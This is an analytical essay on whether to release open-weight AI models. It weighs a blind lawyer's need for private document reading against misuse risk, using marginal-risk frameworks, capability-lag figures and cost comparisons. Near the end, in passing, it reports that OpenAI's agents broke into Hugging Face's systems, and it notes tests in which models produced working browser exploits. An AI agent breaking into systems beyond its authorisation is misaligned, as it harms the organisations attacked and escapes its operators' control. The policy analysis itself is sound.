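Civil-rights groups mostly supported open weights because outsiders can examine them for bias. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024), four organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that openness helps independent auditors but shouldn't exempt anyone from regulation. For example, an employer that screens applicants with an open model should have to audit it like any other model.

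That comment mentions disabled people several times, noting that hiring tests can be inaccessible to them, exam software can flag their movements as cheating, and a child-welfare algorithm might single out their families. The coalition also wanted explanations of AI systems in formats disabled people can read. The comment didn't discuss disabled people who use open models themselves, and no disability organisation signed it.

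Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, welcomed NTIA's report and listed "accessibility" among the things openness preserves, by which it apparently meant wide availability rather than access for disabled people. The Open Technology Institute also welcomed the report, for its attention to competition, research and public safety (New America, *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance*, 2024).

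Sharma describes a letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations opposing broad restrictions on open models. Many of them stand to gain; Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run open models. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread, and for placing more responsibility on the firms that provide access to models.

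Security researchers are more worried but disagree on a remedy. Withers's comment to NTIA listed both dangers and benefits of open weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at certain chokepoints, but not after the weights are public.

Disability organisations have asked for private tools mostly in their own research and resolutions. They came closest to the debate over open weights when a response to the White House's 2025 consultation supported open-source AI for accessibility. NTIA's summary of its recommendations, the June executive order and MacCarthy's proposal all discuss open or powerful models without mentioning disabled users, though one of the other 331 comments to NTIA may have raised their needs.

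## How should the need be weighed against the safety cost?

A blind lawyer who runs an existing open-weight model on her own computer gains a lot and adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse. Deciding whether to release a new model's weights is harder, because the same files are available to her, to hospitals and to anyone planning an attack. Her need is a good reason to release models that are good at reading and fit on her machine, but a much weaker reason to release the most capable ones.

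### Using a model and releasing one

Anyone who wants to misuse Qwen3.8 27B can already download it, whether or not the lawyer does. She might still add a little risk. A stranger could use her copy if she left it open to the internet by mistake, and her download adds one to the count developers use to gauge their models' popularity. But she can turn off outside access, and one download won't change Alibaba's plans.

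A developer's decision about whether to release a model's weights applies to everyone at once. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. An unrestricted release that gives the model to a lawyer who needs confidentiality also gives it to the professional teams.

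Releasing a model's weights also can't be undone, while a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later. Download sites can remove a model after its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, describes this as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but it doesn't stop someone who has already saved a copy.

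The lawyer's harmless use of the model therefore doesn't show that Alibaba was right to release it. Even if the release was a mistake, that wouldn't make it wrong for her to use the model now that it is public.

### What marginal risk measures

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. For a single kind of harm, the idea comes down to a subtraction:

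marginal risk = chance of harm with the new model available − chance of harm with the tools people already have

If criminals using existing tools have a 10% chance of breaking into a particular clinic this year, and a new model raises that to 12%, its marginal risk is 2 percentage points. The numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating them, which could apply to the Firefox attacks described earlier as follows:

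1. Identify the threat. A criminal reads a security fix that Firefox's developers have published but not yet sent to users, and works out how to attack the flaw.
2. Assess the existing risk. Skilled programmers could already do this by hand.
3. Assess the existing defences. Firefox can update itself, which limits how long an attack works.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, but a test doesn't show how many criminals would do the same.
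5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. The developers could send out fixes sooner, or use the same models to find flaws first.
6. State the uncertainties. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers have $1,000 but lack the skill, or how many could have got the same help from a closed model.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In one of two preliminary assessments of their own, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches for security flaws, partly because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with such a model. That judgement is from early 2024 and needs revisiting after results like Epoch AI's.

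They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open models made such images much easier to produce than Photoshop did, and many could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. So a small model can still be unsafe, although the lawyer's model writes only text and can't produce these images.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. Measurements of the risk are also mostly missing. Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the testing of 37 open-weight model families released between the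 start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the paper's four criteria, and most met none.

### When small steps add up

Marginal risk depends on what the new model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. AI developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

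How much risk OpenAI's gpt-oss appears to add can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss. Compared with those two, gpt-oss added very little. But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance, so the result could be very different if gpt-oss were compared with a world without such models.

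Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster was 1% before open-weight models existed, and ten releases each added 0.2 percentage points. Each developer could truthfully call its contribution small, but the chance would have tripled to 3%. A fixed limit of 2% would have blocked the sixth release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting such a limit before measuring marginal risk, to avoid a "boiling frog" scenario in which nobody notices the total rising.

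*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the British research organisation GovAI, adds that some harms grow with the number of users even when an equally flawed model is already available. Bad health advice is one example, and misread contracts would be another. A second model that drops the word "not" causes more harm if it reaches people who weren't relying on the first.

Fixed limits also have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that such limits could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another deprives honest users of it and may prevent very little harm. Better defences can also lower the total risk, so it doesn't have to rise with every release.

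It is probably most sensible to use both measures, with marginal risk for comparing releases and a limit on total risk that no comparison can override. The limit should be in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same percentage rise would cause far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks, because heart attacks are a much more common cause of death.

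### Does equal access require open weights?

Some people would object to weighing the lawyer's need against safety at all. They would say she has a right to read her clients' files as privately as her sighted colleagues do. Because there are few blind lawyers, small gains for everyone else could always outweigh their need in an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits. Treating equal access as a right prevents those gains from deciding the matter.

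But open weights are only one way to meet the right to read privately. A closed model that ran on her laptop and read as accurately would serve her equally well. Other people also have rights at stake, including the patients whose records an attacker might steal.

The argument from rights shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to restrict the model she uses. They should be able to name the alternative and show that it works for her. Asking a colleague isn't enough if she works alone, and neither is a phone maker's model that refuses to describe an injury in a criminal case.

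### Necessary, least risky and worth it

Courts in many countries judge limits on rights by whether they are proportionate. A similar test works for local use of AI, which is justified if it is necessary for the purpose, there is no less risky way to achieve that purpose, and the benefit is worth the added harm.

The lawyer's own use is easy to justify. It may not be strictly necessary, since many clients would accept a suitable cloud contract, but it adds almost no risk, so outsiders have little reason to object.

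A new release has to clear a higher bar, because there are several less risky ways to help her:

- A company could build a closed reading model into laptops, as Google builds Gemini Nano into phones.
- A developer could give the weights only to people whose identity it has checked. Özcan and colleagues suggest this for some advanced models in high-stakes fields and compare it with restricted access to medical databases.
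- A developer could let defenders use the model first and publish the weights some months later.

Giving weights to verified lawyers would protect their clients' files, but a single leak would make the weights public. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta meant only for approved researchers in 2023, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Delaying public release is more reliable because it doesn't depend on thousands of people keeping the weights private. It would also inconvenience the lawyer little, since she could use the previous model for six more months, but it achieves less if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

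Whether the benefit is worth the harm depends largely on the model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for a lawyer who needs to work offline to run herself. Its release might help her indirectly, since developers use large models to train small ones, but that is a weak reason to accept its risks. A small reading model would help her directly, and the added risk is probably smaller. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures, such as simplified testing, for models well below the frontier.

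### Will small models stay harmless?

Small models roughly meet blind users' needs for typed pages today, but stronger models do better on handwriting, long documents and legal questions. If only large models were dangerous, governments could restrict the most capable releases with little effect on blind users' access to typed pages, but the restrictions would affect the other tasks more. Sighted people are also poorly placed to decide what is good enough for blind users.

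Small models are also catching up with large ones. Epoch AI's August 2025 comparison put the lag at 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models to particular tests. The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that a version of Gemma 4 brought GPT-4o's performance to a phone after 23 months, but he relies on one programming test.

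Dangerous abilities also spread to open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trailed closed ones in its hacking tests by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

| What is catching up | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models of any size, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
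| Open-weight models of any size, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, 2026 |
| Open-weight models of any size, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Models for one gaming graphics card, general ability | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |
| Models for a phone, one programming test | 23 months | Tunguz, 2026 |

None of these figures measures how soon a home computer will match today's best hacking models. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that in about 18 months one gaming card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. His company works on local AI, so he has a reason to be optimistic. NIST reports that GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February 2026. If Osman is right, that level of hacking ability will reach home computers roughly two years after it first appeared.

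*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 to produce today would cost $100 to $200 next year, and using AI to read a client's file would also become cheaper.

A ban on releasing anything as capable as today's best models might therefore have no effect on the lawyer this year but block her next upgrade in 2028. How much that harms her depends on which abilities the rule limits. If it limits general ability, it will eventually stop her from getting a model that reads better. A rule about hacking or biological weapons would leave developers free to improve handwriting recognition, provided they can do so without also making the model better at attacks. Nobody has shown how far a general model's reading can improve without its hacking ability improving too.

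Until then, the lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to prepare, according to AISI. If developers held back weights for another six months, a lag of 4 to 7 months would become 10 to 13 months.

### Speaking for disabled users

Companies have many reasons to release open weights, including competition, research and selling the chips that run them. A blind lawyer's needs attract more sympathy than a chip maker's revenue, so it is reasonable to worry that companies will cite those needs to defend releases they made for other reasons. Disability organisations have rarely asked for open weights and, as far as their published positions show, have never asked companies to release the largest models.

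A developer's other choices give some indication of how seriously it takes blind users' needs. These choices include testing the model on photographs that blind people took, making it installable with a screen reader, offering a version that fits on an ordinary laptop, and having the model report when it can't read a word. A company that has done none of this may still be right to release its model, but it should defend the release on other grounds.

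A company's motives don't lessen her need, though. Even if a developer released Qwen purely to win customers, she can still use it to read her client's contract. The people who would lose the tool should also have a say in any restriction, which means asking blind professionals before concluding that small models are enough for them.

### One lawyer and 400 pages

Suppose a blind lawyer who works alone receives 400 scanned pages, 60 of them handwritten. She could use a model on her phone, an open-weight model on a workstation, a cloud service with zero data retention (ZDR), or a human reader who has signed a confidentiality agreement. No study has compared all four, so the numbers below are assumptions:

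- Each page has five details that matter, such as names, dates and sums, which makes 1,700 typed details and 300 handwritten ones.
- The phone misreads 5% of typed details and 40% of handwritten ones. The workstation misreads 0.5% and 10%, the cloud model 0.2% and 4%, and the human reader 0.2% and 2%.
- She fails to notice half of the mistakes.
- The workstation costs $4,000 and lasts for 30 files of this size.
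- The cloud service charges $10 per million tokens and uses 2,500 tokens a page.
- The reader earns $40 an hour and takes four minutes a page.

| Option | Who else sees the file | Who might notice misuse | Mistakes | Mistakes she misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model, offline | Nobody | Nobody | 205 | 103 | Nothing extra |
| Workstation | Nobody | Nobody | 39 | 19 | $133 |
| ZDR cloud service | The host's computers, briefly | The host's automated checks | 15 | 8 | $10 |
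| Human reader | The reader | The reader | 9 | 5 | $1,067 |

On these assumptions, the phone is useful only for finding out what each page is. If her client and any court order allow it, and she can get the right terms, the cloud service is the obvious choice. It makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the workstation and costs much less.

If the file can't go to a cloud host, she would do best to combine two of the options. The workstation could read the typed pages and the human reader the handwritten ones, leaving about 15 mistakes, of which she would miss 7. The reader would see 60 pages instead of 400, and the cost would be about $293. Speed isn't a problem, because even at 20 tokens a second the workstation could write out all 400 pages in about four hours, plus time to process the images.

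The workstation's error rate on handwriting matters most, because handwriting accounts for 30 of its 39 mistakes. If that rate were 2.3% instead of 10%, the workstation alone would match the cloud service and she wouldn't need the reader. She can roughly estimate the rate by having the reader check ten handwritten pages against the model's version. With 50 details on those pages, she should expect about five mistakes if the rate is 10% and about one if it is 2.3%.

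Changing the other assumptions affects the comparison less. If she noticed more of the mistakes, every option would improve in proportion. The human reader might do even better, because a person can tell her that a word is illegible. The workstation's price matters only if she has four or fewer such files over the machine's lifetime, in which case paying someone to read everything would be cheaper.

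Monitoring hardly affects her choice. She isn't planning an attack, so the host's misuse checks mainly expose her to false alarms.

### What a restriction would cost her

The same example gives a rough idea of what she would lose if nobody had released a suitable open-weight model. With the cloud also ruled out and no closed model to run on a laptop instead, she would have to pay the reader for all 400 pages. That would cost about $770 more than using the reader and the workstation together, and the reader would see the whole file, though she would end up with slightly fewer mistakes.

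If 5,000 professionals were in her position and each had ten such files a year, the restriction would cost them about $39 million a year. If releasing the model raised the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm would be $50 million a year, more than the benefit to these professionals. If it raised the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm would be $5 million a year, and releasing the model would be clearly better for them than withholding it.

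These figures are also invented, and they leave out everyone else who would use the model and the value of not having to show a client's file to a stranger. But people who agree about the lawyer can still disagree about the release, because a tenfold difference in marginal risk reverses the result. For most models, nobody has measured marginal risk anywhere near that precisely.

### The same pages in a hospital

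Suppose instead that a hospital receives 400 such pages every working day, and that its staff can see the originals and miss only one mistake in twenty. Over 250 days, they would miss about 480 mistakes with the workstation's model and 190 with the cloud service. They may miss more than that, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

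The cloud service would cost about $2,500 a year and human readers about $267,000. A hospital with a suitable contract for patient data therefore has less reason to insist on a local model than the lawyer does. If it wants one for control, or because national rules leave no suitable cloud service, it can afford a server that runs a much larger model. The hospital should check that model's error rate on its own records, and it can also do its own monitoring.

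A blind doctor at the hospital might miss ten times as many mistakes as her sighted colleagues. Unlike the solo lawyer, she works with people already allowed to see the records, and the hospital could assign one of them to check the handwritten pages and drug doses.

Hospitals are also among the likely victims when dangerous models become public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement about whether open models help defenders enough to offset this risk. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that they do. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and he expects the same tools to stop many more attacks. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging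 Face has engineers who could start using a new model during an attack. Many hospitals don't, so even if they gain a useful reading tool from one open model, they could be slow to defend themselves against attacks that use the next one.
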